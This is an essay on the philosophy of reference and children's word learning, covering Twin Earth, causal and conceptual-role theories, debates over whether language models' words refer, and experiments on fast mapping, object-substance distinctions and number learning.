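Putnam's Twin Earth, where XYZ takes the place of water, is the clearest reason to think that there are such facts. Putnam asked readers to consider 1750, when nobody on either planet knew modern chemistry. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth accept exactly the same sentences about what they call "water", and their liquids stimulate their senses in the same way, so their whole webs of belief match. Putnam nevertheless judged that the man's word already referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

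Chemists usually think they found out what people had been drinking and calling "water" all along. This fits Putnam's judgment better than the view that in 1750 the word applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. But Putnam's judgment is still about an imaginary case.

Saul Kripke, in lectures of 1970 later published as *Naming and Necessity*, gave examples in which people use a name to refer to someone successfully even though they know very little about him or have false beliefs about him. Many people know of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet they refer to Feynman when they use his name. Kripke also imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. Suppose all that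 someone believes about Gödel is that he proved this result. On the view that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, she has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought it clear that she has been talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

If this is right, the Principle of Charity needs at least Jackman's amendment, which here would add an unspoken belief that by "Gödel" one means the person others mean.

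Kripke offered a different explanation. Someone gives a person a name, those present teach it to others, and they teach it to others in turn. A later speaker refers to the original bearer because her use of the name goes back to him through this chain. Kripke added that each person must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he learned the name through a chain that leads back to the emperor, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

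### Water and the number four

Block's two-factor theory seems well suited to these cases, since it separates a word's conceptual role from its reference. But Fodor and Lepore objected, in their book on holism, that the theory doesn't explain why the two factors go together. For example, it doesn't explain why a word with the conceptual role of "water" couldn't refer to the number four.

Suppose a person uses the word "water" as we do, but it refers to the number four. When she is thirsty she looks for what she calls "water", infers that it is wet, and turns on a tap to get some. Yet her sentence "There's water in this glass" is true only if the number four is in the glass. Nobody thinks there are such people, but if a word's role and its reference are independent, any role should be able to go with any reference.

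If a speaker's word "water" referred to the number four while "glass", "in" and "wet" referred to the usual things, nearly all her beliefs about water would be false. But if the referents of her other words changed to match, her beliefs could all stay true. So assuming that most of her beliefs are true does little to settle what "water" refers to.

A better answer is that the external factor depends on causes, and numbers don't cause anything. The example of water also shows why the two factors match. People learn most of what they believe about water by drinking it and washing in it, or from other people who have, so the same liquid prompts the word and shapes its conceptual role. This doesn't guarantee that every word's role will suit its reference. A theory of reference shouldn't guarantee that either, because in Kripke's story the role of the name "Gödel" fits Schmidt, but the name refers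 to Gödel. The theory needs to allow for such mismatches while explaining why wild ones don't occur.

Block also thought that conceptual role influences reference, by determining what kind of outside fact matters for a word. People treat "water" as a word for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff around them, and would say that a perfect imitation wasn't really water. A word that people use in this way refers to a substance they have been in contact with, so it can't refer to a number. This answers Fodor and Lepore, provided that contact can help fix reference in the way Block needs.

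### Putting the causes into the role

Harman's theory has only one factor, so it has no matching problem. Because his "long-armed" roles extend outside the body, a word that water didn't normally prompt wouldn't have the role of "water".

Harman thus counts causes as part of a word's role, while Block treats them as a separate factor. Putnam, who used arguments like Quine's in the late 1970s, raised a difficulty for both. Suppose we add to our theory the sentence "'Water' refers to the liquid that causes people to say 'water'." This sentence becomes part of the web, so a proxy scheme will reinterpret "causes" and "refers" along with everything else, and the sentence will be true in that scheme too.

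David Lewis answered that this misunderstands the proposal. The theory requires that words actually refer to what causes their use, and it isn't enough for the sentence about causes to come out true. In the four-object world, the cat prompts people to say "Tabitha" and the dog does not, and we can't change that by using the word "prompts" for something else. I think Lewis is right, since any explanation has to be put into words, and nobody thinks a virus stops causing a disease when we reinterpret "causes".

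Davidson, who located the evidence in outer objects rather than at the body's surface, relied on causes in yet another way. He held that it takes two people to identify the object that prompts a word. When a rabbit runs past, a chain of causes leads from the rabbit, through reflected light and the speaker's eyes, to the word. Looking at her alone, we could choose any link in the chain as the thing she is talking about. But if a second person responds to the same scene, another chain runs from the rabbit to him, and the two chains meet at the rabbit. The light that enters her eyes and the activity in her nerves are not part of his chain.

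This rules out the private links, but both people also share access to the rabbit's ear and the rabbit's present stage. Davidson accepted that part of Quine's conclusion. He thought that an interpreter needs to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, and that if several ways of assigning referents to words do this, none is better than the others.

Lewis thought that reference depends partly on naturalness, because some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, whatever language people speak. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. An interpretation of a language is better if it fits what people say and assigns natural properties to their words. Being a cat is far from fundamental, but being the proxy of a cat is further still, since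 defining it requires defining cats first and then adding the proxy function. The better interpretation is therefore the ordinary one, on which "is a cat" applies to cats. "Tabitha" then has to refer to the cat and not the dog for "Tabitha is a cat" to be true.

Someone brought up on the proxy scheme could take it as basic and define ours from it by running the function backwards, which would make our properties the complicated ones. Lewis answered that a property's naturalness doesn't depend on the scheme someone starts with. Quine would not have accepted this substantial claim about the world, and it is hard to see how experience could test it. Lewis's answer also helps less with words for things that people have grouped for their own purposes, such as "sofa" or "weekday". Williams discusses several objections to Lewis's proposal and describes his own work as sharpening the puzzles about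 reference without resolving them.

### Which cause, and how to be wrong

Causes alone don't explain reference either. The first difficulty is that they don't settle which kind of thing a word names. Suppose a person once pointed at a rabbit and introduced the word "rabbit" for things of that kind. The animal was a rabbit, but it was also a mammal, an animal and something good to eat. The causal chain that leads back from our use of the word ends at something that belongs to all of these kinds.

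Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes this point about "water". The word's history explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have never encountered XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Wherever there has been water there has been oxygen, so every causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen.

Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for H₂O. Ostertag replies that chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of drinking water, which contains other things. Their usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept any normal mixture of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element), but one running a very sensitive experiment may not. To defer to the right use, a speaker would need some idea of which use is right.

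The natural solution is that the person who introduced the word had some idea what sort of thing he was naming, for example a kind of animal or a liquid. But then his other beliefs and concepts help to fix what the word refers to, which an atomist can't allow.

The second difficulty is explaining mistakes. At dusk, a hare may cause someone to say "rabbit". If a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, then "rabbit" refers to rabbits and to hares at dusk, and she has said something true. On such a theory, nobody could apply a word to the wrong thing.

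Fodor's solution was that "rabbit" refers to rabbits because the word's causal link with hares depends on its link with rabbits, but not the other way round. Hares cause her to say "rabbit" only because rabbits do and she mistakes hares for rabbits. If rabbits had never led her to use the word, hares wouldn't either. But if she learned to tell hares from rabbits, rabbits would still prompt the word.

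This gives the right answer for hares, but it is less clear that it does for causes closer to the speaker. Rabbits usually cause her to say "rabbit" by looking a certain way, so one might argue that the word's link with rabbits depends on its link with that look. Fodor replied that no single look is essential, because people also recognise rabbits by their droppings, their tracks and what others tell them. That seems true of an adult who knows a good deal about rabbits. But her beliefs largely connect these ways of recognising rabbits, although Fodor insisted that she needn't have any particular one of those beliefs.

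Some words refer to things that can't cause anyone to use them. The number four can't cause anyone to say "water", which helped to answer the matching question, but it can't cause anyone to say "four" either. A causal theorist needs another account of number words, and the obvious candidate is their role in counting and arithmetic. Fodor and Lepore also acknowledge the old problem of two names for one thing, which they trace to the logician Gottlob Frege. They say that returning to theories of this kind is what remains if conceptual role theories fail, but they don't recommend it.

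Each kind of theory seems to depend on part of the other, because the web of belief can't fix reference without causes, and some of a person's beliefs and intentions are needed to determine which causes count.

### Words learned from text alone

Researchers have argued over the same questions about large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed that such a system can't learn meanings from text alone. They imagined an octopus that learns to use "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on two people's messages but couldn't pick out a coconut.

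Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply with conceptual role theory. The meaning of "postage stamp", for example, depends on its connections with paying, letters and delivery, and people could recognise kinds of stamps that nobody has yet made. They regard reference as one optional part of a word's role, and think a model can recover much of the rest from text because human thought produced that text. Their view is more persuasive for "justice" than for "rabbit".

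Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) start instead from Kripke and Putnam. Words in the training text have histories that lead back to things, so a model's "Peano" may refer to Peano, just as it does when a person knows the name only from one mistaken web page. Ostertag's point about oxygen was an objection to this argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that borrowing a name takes an intention, as the aardvark example shows, and that models have no suitable intentions. They also argue that following the rules for "and" isn't enough to mean *and*, because a simple electrical circuit can have the same pattern. But human reasoning with "and" has that pattern too, so the objection also depends on their claim that nothing else in a model gives its sentences content.

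They support that claim partly by arguing that a model encodes "bat" identically whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true of the first step of processing, but later steps take the surrounding words into account. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), raise a problem for the view that models only inherit reference. Models sometimes invent names for new things, and a new name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Crediting models with intentions would explain how such names refer.

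*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether models' patterns of inference resemble those that Harman's theory describes. But in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that models may have a derivative kind of reference, because training turns traces of people's dealings with things into stable numerical relations. He also reports the view of Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that relations between words are not enough for reference, and that a model's internal states must carry information about the world and have been selected for doing so.

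However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes systems that process images as well as text, operate other software and adjust to the results. Such a system has something like Sellars's moves into language and out of it, so the octopus is a poor model of it. If it learned to say "rabbit" when its camera shows one, we could still ask, as Quine's linguist did about "gavagai", whether the word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, since every picture of a rabbit is also a picture of rabbit parts.

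## How children learn their first words

The linguist who hears "gavagai" can match it with words she already has, but an infant has no earlier language to translate into, and the scene in front of her is just as open to interpretation. If words also get their meanings from their connections with other words, it is hard to see how she could learn her first one.

Quine described how a child might learn her first words in the third chapter of *Word and Object* and at greater length in *The Roots of Reference* (1974). In the earlier book he said he would not go into detail about the order in which children really learn things. But he did think that a child's words refer to separate objects only once she has learned some grammar.

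### From "Mama" to "another apple"

A babbling baby happens to say something like "Mama" while her mother's face is in view. Her mother makes a fuss of her, and this reward makes the baby more likely to repeat the sound in similar situations. Quine took this mechanism from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. If a breeze was blowing at the time, the baby may also tend to say "Mama" when she feels a breeze, but nobody rewards that, so the tendency dies out. Later she starts to imitate what she hears and no longer has to produce a word by chance first.

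When a child first learns to say "Mama", she uses it as a whole sentence. Quine counted it, along with "Milk", among the simplest observation sentences, which a child can learn before she knows any other words.

Because no two glimpses of a face are the same, a child can learn something general from rewards only if she already finds some things more alike than others. Otherwise, a dozen rewards for saying "Red" at red things would no more prompt her to say it at a thirteenth red thing than at a blue one. Quine therefore credited the child with a "prelinguistic quality space", in which some stimulations lie closer together than others. He suggested mapping it by rewarding her for saying "Red" in front of something crimson, discouraging her in front of something yellow, and then seeing what she says about pink and orange. If she says "Red" to pink but not to orange, crimson is closer to pink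 than to orange in her quality space.

Quine noticed that a child needs more than a single scale of likeness to learn words. When she is learning "ball", a red ball has to seem more like a green ball than like a red kerchief. When she is learning "red", the red ball has to seem more like the red kerchief.

At first, in Quine's view, a child's words don't refer to separate things. When her mother comes back into the room, that is more mama, just as another puddle is more water. To master "apple", she has to learn how much of what she sees counts as one apple and how much as another. Quine called this *divided reference*. "Shoe", "pair of shoes" and "footwear" all cover the same stuff, but "shoe" and "pair of shoes" divide it differently, and "footwear" doesn't divide it at all.

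A child who says "apples" when she sees a heap of apples may not yet understand that the word refers to individual apples. She may be using it for apple stuff in heaps, as "warm water" is a phrase for one sort of water. She could go on to use "blocks" and "balls" in the same way, and it might be a long time before anyone noticed. According to Quine, the only way to find out is to talk with her about "that apple", "not that apple", "the same apple" and "another apple". She can't learn these expressions one at a time, since the use of each depends on the others. She picks them up in longer phrases and adjusts them to one another until she talks as other people do. Quine compared her to someone climbing a chimney by pressing against both sides.

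She can then reinterpret her earliest words. She now sees her mother as one person who goes away and comes back, so "Mama" becomes a name, while "water" stays much as it was.

In *The Roots of Reference*, Quine held that a child fully refers to objects only later still, when she learns pronouns and relative clauses such as "the dog that barked". He also explained how she might get from one-word sentences to lasting truths such as "Snow is white". She first learns to say yes to "White?" when she sees snow. The word "snow" then comes to affect her somewhat as snow itself does, so she says yes to "White?" even when she only hears "snow".

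### One Dalmatian, many meanings

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word could mean dogs, mammals, Dalmatians, or Max. It could also mean spotted things, running things, the front half of a dog, undetached dog parts, or every dog except Labradors. Nobody gives the child a list of things that aren't dogs, yet two- and three-year-olds often work out roughly what such a word applies to from a handful of examples.

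This is the child's version of the gavagai problem, and psychologists who write about word learning regularly credit Quine with it. It is also an objection to his own account of learning, in which the child slowly builds up a habit through rewards. That account doesn't seem to fit children's ability to learn a word from one or two examples.

### What children assume about a new word

In 1978 the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett showed nursery-school children two trays, one blue and one an unusual olive green. An adult asked each child to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many brought the olive tray. Xu and Tenenbaum report that about half still remembered something about the new word roughly five weeks later. Carey called this quick first guess *fast mapping*.

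The request helped the children a good deal, because "not the blue one" strongly implied that "chromium" was a colour. Carey later emphasised that such first meanings are only partial. They can also be short-lived. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found in 2008 that two-year-olds who had correctly picked out the object a new word named did badly when tested on the word five minutes later. In an experiment with 354 three- and four-year-olds, children remembered new names for objects, colours, shapes and textures after five minutes, but after a week they did better than chance only on object names.

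Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel (1988) studied two assumptions that would shorten the list of possible meanings: that a new word names a whole object, and that an object has only one name. They showed three-year-olds a model of a lung and asked whether "trachea" meant the whole thing or just the tube at the top. Children who had no name for the object usually chose the whole thing. Children who already had a name for it more often chose the part.

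That difference comes from the other assumption, that each thing has only one name. When Markman and Wachtel put out a familiar object and a strange one and asked for one by a made-up name, children tended to hand over the strange one. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020), in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, pooled 146 measurements of this effect from 48 papers. On average, children chose the strange object more often than chance by 1.27 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology.

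But children don't seem to start out with this assumption fully formed. Justin Halberda found that when they heard a new word, 14-month-olds tended to look at the familiar object, 16-month-olds showed no preference, and 17-month-olds looked at the unfamiliar one. The effect is weaker in children who are learning several languages and so regularly hear two names for one thing. When Lewis and colleagues gave children extra practice with the familiar object's name, the children became more likely to connect the new word with the other object. So experience with language seems to produce at least some of the effect.

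Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) tested which features children rely on when they extend a name to new objects. In such experiments, as Smith, Jones and Landau describe them, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax", and asks what else has that name. In the 1988 study, the original dax was a small wooden U. Two- and three-year-olds mostly accepted other U-shaped objects as daxes, including much bigger ones and ones made of quite different materials, and rejected objects of the same material but a different shape. Shape mattered less when the experimenters only asked which objects went together, without naming any.

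If a child hears a word used for Max, a Dalmatian, and assumes it names a whole thing and everything shaped like it, she can rule out his front half and his spots as meanings. But such assumptions can't be strict rules. If she allowed only one name per thing, she couldn't learn that Max is a dog, an animal and a Dalmatian.

### Whether objects come before grammar

In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested Quine's view directly. They reasoned that if he was right, a child who hasn't yet learned the grammar of "a", "another" and plurals should extend a word for a solid object and a word for a gooey substance in the same way, to whatever looks similar.

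Their first experiment involved 24 children with an average age of two years and one month. An experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar solid object, such as a copper plumbing fitting shaped like a T, and said "This is my blicket." The child then saw a T made of white plastic next to a few bits of copper, and the experimenter asked which was the blicket. On other trials the new word named a substance, such as hair gel in a single pile. The child then chose between the same gel in several small piles and a different substance, such as hand cream with gritty bits in it, in one pile like the original.

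The children mostly chose the other T over the bits of copper, and the same gel over the similarly shaped pile. This may have been because the objects had more striking shapes than the blobs. In a second experiment, the experimenters therefore used plain objects, such as half eggs and pyramids, and arranged the substances into elaborate shapes. They also tested an older group.

| Average age | Chose the match in shape and number, after hearing a name for a solid object | Chose the match in shape and number, after hearing a name for a substance |
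|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 89% | 32% |
| 2 years 7 months | 91% | 16% |

Half the children heard grammar that distinguished the object ("a blicket") from the substance ("some stad"), and half heard "my blicket" and "my stad", which didn't, but this made no difference. Soja and colleagues also recorded the children at play and scored how well each used "a", plurals and number words. Among the two-year-olds, the score had almost no relation to how sharply a child distinguished objects from substances (the correlations were 0.06 and 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). A third experiment showed that a preference for whole objects couldn't explain the results. When nobody named anything, two-year-olds picked the intact object to play with 65 per cent of the time.

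These results are strong evidence against the claim that children need grammar to tell objects from stuff. Soja and colleagues admitted that they were "cognitivizing" Quine, who avoided talk of children's concepts. They also separated two claims he could have made. The first is that young children don't distinguish objects from substances at all. The second is that they don't think of an object as *one* thing they could count, rather than as a portion of T-shaped experience. They tested the second with the pieces of copper. Children did much better on this test than children of about the same age did in other experiments, where the wrong choice was an intact object of the original material but another shape. Those children chose correctly 73 per cent of the time in one experiment and no better than chance in another. Children seem to have done so well with the copper because a scatter of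 pieces couldn't be a blicket at all.

Quine had left room for some of this when he wrote that, without clearer criteria, one can hardly say how far a child grasps the identity of physical objects before she masters divided reference. Psychologists have since found criteria that don't need language. Fei Xu and Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy that came out from behind a screen and went back, then a different toy that did the same. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants didn't seem surprised to find only one toy. But they were surprised if they had first seen both toys at once, so they could keep track of two separate bodies. In 2002 Xu reported that even nine-month-olds expected two toys if they had heard two different names, "a duck" and "a ball", but not if they had heard "a toy" both times. Infants seem to divide the world into bodies before they speak, and words help them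 sort those bodies into kinds.

Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) compared American children with Japanese children, whose language has no grammatical distinction like the one between "a blicket" and "some stad". Two-year-olds in both countries extended names for complicated objects by shape, which Quine's view would not predict. But when the name was for a simple lump of solid material, the American children still went mostly by shape and the Japanese children did not, so grammar seems to influence how children extend names in doubtful cases.

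A rival explanation is that learning names teaches children what to attend to. Children between 17 and 33 months old don't consistently extend the name of a solid thing to other things of the same shape until they know many nouns. Smith and her colleagues gave some 17-month-olds seven weeks of practice with names for things that were alike in shape, and these children then learned new object names faster at home. On this evidence, Quine was wrong about grammar but right that a child's sense of what is similar changes as she learns to talk.

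### Many scenes or one good guess

A single scene leaves a word's meaning open, but a second scene may rule out some possibilities. Smith and Yu (2008) tested whether infants can use this. They showed 12- and 14-month-olds 30 slides, each with two unfamiliar objects, while a voice said two made-up words in an order that didn't show which word went with which object. Across the slides, each of the six words always came with the same object, while the other object kept changing. After less than four minutes of this, the infants heard one word at a time and looked longer at the object that went with it.

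Lila Gleitman, John Trueswell and their colleagues doubted that ordinary life is so orderly. In a 2011 paper whose first author was Tamara Medina, they played adults silent clips of parents talking to toddlers and asked them to guess a word the parent had said. Most clips were close to useless, and only a few let most viewers guess right. The experimenters then showed several clips for each word. Viewers who saw a helpful clip first often guessed the word and kept that guess. The others did not gradually work out the answer from more clips.

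In a 2013 study by Trueswell and colleagues, adults saw several pictures, heard a made-up word and clicked on the picture they thought it meant. When they met the word again after a right guess, they tended to guess right again. After a wrong guess they did no better than chance, even though the correct picture had been among those they saw the previous time. So they seemed to remember only their own guess, which they kept if it fitted the next scene and otherwise dropped. A later experiment by Trueswell, Gleitman and Kristina Woodard found much the same with two- and three-year-olds.

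These results conflict less than they seem to. A faint association is enough to make an infant look longer at an object, but clicking on one requires a decision. Smith and Yu could have measured the same average if each infant had made single guesses and sometimes dropped them. In 2015 Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank found that adults remembered something about the alternatives to their guess when there were few, but much less when there were many, which suggests that memory limits how much people can compare across scenes.

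Neither mechanism would work well from adults' words alone, because speakers often talk about things that aren't in view (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum 2009). Children can do better by working out what the speaker has in mind. Dare Baldwin found that when an adult looked into a bucket and said "Look, a fep!" while an 18-month-old was looking at something else, the child followed the adult's gaze and took the word to name the thing in the bucket. In an experiment by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action.

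Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, built a model that infers the speaker's intention and the meanings of her words at the same time. On a small set of recordings of mothers with their infants, it learned words better than the models they compared it with.

### Three Dalmatians

Suppose an adult shows a child three animals in turn, calls each of them a "fep", and all three are Dalmatians. "Fep" could still mean dog, since every Dalmatian is a dog, but then it would be odd for all three examples to be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum turned this reasoning into a rule. If the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to, and there are *K* such things, then each example has a probability of 1/*K* and *n* examples have a probability of (1/*K*)ⁿ. The rule therefore favors smaller categories that fit the examples, and favors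 them more strongly with each new example.

Suppose 10 of 50 dogs are Dalmatians. The probability of seeing three particular Dalmatians as examples of a word is 1/1,000 if the word means Dalmatian and 1/125,000 if it means dog, so the evidence favours "Dalmatian" by 125 to 1. Suppose also that the learner initially thinks a new word is 20 times as likely to mean dog as Dalmatian, and considers no other meanings.

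| Dalmatians named "fep" | How far the evidence favours "Dalmatian" | Odds after allowing for her expectations | Probability that "fep" means dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 4 to 1 for "dog" | 0.80 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 0.44 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 6.25 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 0.14 |

If the third fep were a Labrador, "Dalmatian" would drop to zero at once.

The table's categories and prior odds are invented, but people change their minds in roughly this way. Xu and Tenenbaum taught made-up words to 22 adults and then to two groups of 36 three- and four-year-olds. The second group of children saw either one toy, which the experimenter named three times, or three different toys, which she named once each. She then held up other toys and asked about each, "Is this a fep?" The table shows how often the children said yes. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables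 and vehicles, but the descriptions use animals.

| What the experimenter named | Other kinds of dog | Animals that weren't dogs |
|---|---|---|
| one terrier, three times | 40% | 17% |
| three terriers | 6% | 0% |
| three different kinds of dog | 75% | 8% |
| three different kinds of animal | 88% | 62% |

Three terriers made the children much more cautious than one terrier did, although they heard the word three times in both cases. A learner who only counted how often the word went with terrier-like sights should have treated the two cases alike. The children seem to have counted terriers. (They were three or four years old and knew the grammar of "a" and "another", so this doesn't bear on Quine's claim about what comes first.)

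Another team of psychologists reported in 2011 that the effect disappears when adults see the examples one after another instead of all together. Molly Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people in 2018 to find out why. They concluded that the effect depends on the order of the trials, such as whether people see the single examples first, and that the timing makes no difference.

The rule can't work alone. If the learner treats every collection of things as an equally likely meaning, the rule always favors the smallest collection that fits the examples, which is just those three Dalmatians, and she would never call anything else a fep. Quine made the same point about the thirteenth red thing. The learner needs to expect some meanings more than others before she can learn anything from the evidence. Xu and Tenenbaum supplied these expectations by considering only the categories in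 a family tree of kinds, which they built from adults' ratings of how similar the objects were.

### Words from one child's camera

Researchers can also test how much a learner needs by training an artificial one. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a child, Sam, wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of six and 25 months. The recordings covered about one per cent of the time he was awake. The network received still frames from the video together with what adults were saying at the time. It learned to give similar vectors to frames and words that had occurred together, and dissimilar vectors to those that had not.

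The researchers then gave the network a word and four of Sam's video frames and had it choose the frame that showed the thing. It chose correctly 62 per cent of the time on 22 common words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It was right only about 35 per cent of the time when the pictures showed unfamiliar examples on a plain background. One child's recordings might have been unusually helpful, so in 2025 Vong and Lake repeated the work with over 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from Sam and two other children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with things, though they differed in what they learned.

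These networks resemble Quine's infant more than anything else in this field does. They associate whole utterances with whole scenes. Nobody built in the assumption that words name whole objects or that each thing has only one name, and the networks don't follow anyone's gaze. Their results suggest that association can teach more than its critics allowed, at least for common words such as "ball" and "car".

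But the network could already detect similarities between images before it was trained on any words, because the researchers had first trained it to recognise what the frames of the video had in common. The test also does not show whether the network could tell one ball from two, because a network that took "ball" as a word for ball stuff, as Quine thought infants take "apple", would choose the right frame just as often.

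### How much innate similarity explains

The objection that every scene fits countless meanings works only against the view that children start with no preferences among those meanings. Quine never held that view. He wrote in 1969 that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms of learning-readiness". A child who sees Labradors as similar to other dogs will never consider that "dog" might mean "dog other than a Labrador", so she needs no argument against that meaning.

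Still, a scale of similarity between stimulations is not enough to explain the experiments. Two-year-olds judge similarity by shape for a T and by material for gel, so they must first have noticed what sort of thing they are dealing with. Quine had conceded that a red ball is like different things in different respects, and one could add respects to his quality space until it fits the results. But the space would then contain the distinction between objects and substances, which he had expected children to learn with the help of grammar.

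Baldwin's bucket experiment is harder to explain on Quine's account. The child is looking at the wrong object when she hears "fep", and conditioning should attach the word to that object. Quine could reply that she also sees the adult's gaze and has learned to follow it. That is plausible, but it makes her success depend on understanding other people at least as much as on her sense of similarity.

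None of this is evidence against Quine's claim that reference is inscrutable. The children who chose a second T over scattered bits of copper showed that "blicket" didn't just mean copper to them, but not that it meant a T rather than an *undetached part* of a T, because the second T also has undetached parts and the scattered bits aren't undetached parts of a T. Psychologists assume that children mean whole objects, just as the linguist assumes it about the speakers of Jungle. This assumption is sensible because it explains what children do more simply than the alternatives, and Quine didn't doubt that it was sensible.

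Quine's account gives the child a way into language that requires no other words. A philosopher who follows Sellars would have to adjust it, because Sellars holds that even "red" gets its meaning partly from sentences that an infant doesn't know yet. Such a philosopher has to say either that the infant's "Mama" doesn't mean anything yet, or that its meaning will change as she learns the rest of the language.

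## How concepts that depend on one another are learned

A child can learn "Mama" or "Milk" as a whole sentence before she knows any other words, but she can't learn "same" without "another", or "seven" without some other number words. If words like these get their meanings from one another, as conceptual role theories hold, it isn't obvious how anyone could learn the first of them.

### No part before the whole

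Dummett argued from the 1970s onwards that meaning holism can't explain how anyone learns a language. If the meaning of each word depends on the whole language, then someone who hasn't learned the whole language doesn't know what any of its words mean. She would have to learn it all at once, which nobody does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the holist the reply that a child speaks a series of private languages rather than a partly learned English. She has fully mastered each one while she speaks it. But her parents then speak a different language from hers, which brings back the problem of how people with different beliefs understand each other. The reply still has some truth in it, because two-year-olds do use certain adult words with meanings of their own, as psychologists have documented in detail for number words.

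### The concept the learner already has

Fodor's objection applies to anyone who learns by guessing and checking, whether or not holism is true. Suppose a child guesses that "dog" applies to dogs and checks this against what people say. She couldn't have made the guess unless she could already think about dogs. Carey's *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) presents the philosopher Georges Rey's version of the argument.

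1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only out of concepts she already has.
3. The concepts that simple words express can't be defined in terms of other concepts.
4. So nobody learns these concepts, and they must be innate.

Carey counts over 500,000 such words in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. It is hard to believe that babies are born with the concept of a quark.

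Block accepted that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but he thought the hypotheses were about how a word works in reasoning. So a physics student can learn the concept of force by testing guesses about how the word "force" works in reasoning, without having the concept beforehand.

Sarnecki (2012) argues in *Weaving a Web* that Block's holism prevents him from saying that testing a guess can justify a student's use of a new concept. Suppose a student states her guess about "force" using words she knows, such as "push" and "heavy". She tests the guess and it holds up, so she now has the concept of force. But she can now make new inferences with "push", for example that a push is a force. If every inference counts towards a word's meaning, "push" and her other words no longer mean what they did when she made her guess. The evidence supported a claim that she can no longer express,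 so it doesn't justify her use of the new concept.

Sarnecki's own solution is that the change is usually slight, so learning is close enough to rational. He expects bigger changes in children, because a new concept makes more difference to a small system than to a large one. He also suggests that lost hypotheses explain why people can rarely define the words they know.

He concedes too much to his own argument here. The student's evidence included what she saw when she pulled on a spring balance, and after learning "force" she still accepts the same observation sentences in the same circumstances. She can check whether her theory, stated in her new vocabulary, still predicts those readings. She keeps this evidence if at least some sentences each connect with experience as a whole sentence, as Quine thought observation sentences do.

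### Climbing the chimney

Quine's answer to the problem of where to start was that the child "scrambles up an intellectual chimney". A climber in a chimney has no ledge to stand on, but she can move one foot up while her back and other foot hold her in place. Similarly, the child develops rough habits with "same apple", "another apple" and related phrases and adjusts them to one another, so she doesn't need to master one word before starting on the next.

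Quine gave one illustration, which he admitted was unrealistic. A child who can say "Mama" and "Daddy" learns to say "Same-person" when adults show her Mama twice in quick succession, or Daddy twice, but not when they show her one and then the other. She now has something like the idea that Mama and Daddy are different people, though she can't yet separate "same" from "person". Quine thought two children could end up speaking identically after learning in very different ways.

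This picture is attractive but vague. It doesn't specify what the child relies on while her words are still half-learned, or how she gets from rough habits to a concept she didn't have before. Susan Carey, the psychologist who studied fast mapping, has tried to fill these gaps. She calls the process *Quinian bootstrapping*, and her main example is counting.

### What infants can do with quantities

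Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, credits infants with three abilities that involve number.

The first is keeping track of a few objects at once. An infant who has watched someone put crackers into two buckets will crawl to the one with more if the numbers are small. She seems to have a mental symbol for each cracker but none for their number. The system stops working at three or four objects.

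The second is a sense of approximate quantity, which also works for large collections. It depends on ratios, so it distinguishes 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11.

The third comes with language and allows a child to distinguish one thing from several, as in "a dog" and "some dogs".

None of these can represent exactly seven. The first stops before seven, the second is too imprecise, and the third has only a few crude categories. On Carey's account, a child who learns what "seven" means can therefore think something she couldn't think before.

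### From a rhyme to a number

American middle-class children can recite the start of the number list shortly after their second birthday. They can also point at toys one by one as they recite, but the list means no more to them than "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".

The usual test of which number words children understand is to put out a pile of toys, such as plastic fish, and ask for a certain number of them. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* reports that children of about two and a half often hand over one fish when asked for "one fish" and several when asked for any other number. They treat "two" and "six" alike, roughly as words for "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months after "one", then "three", then "four".

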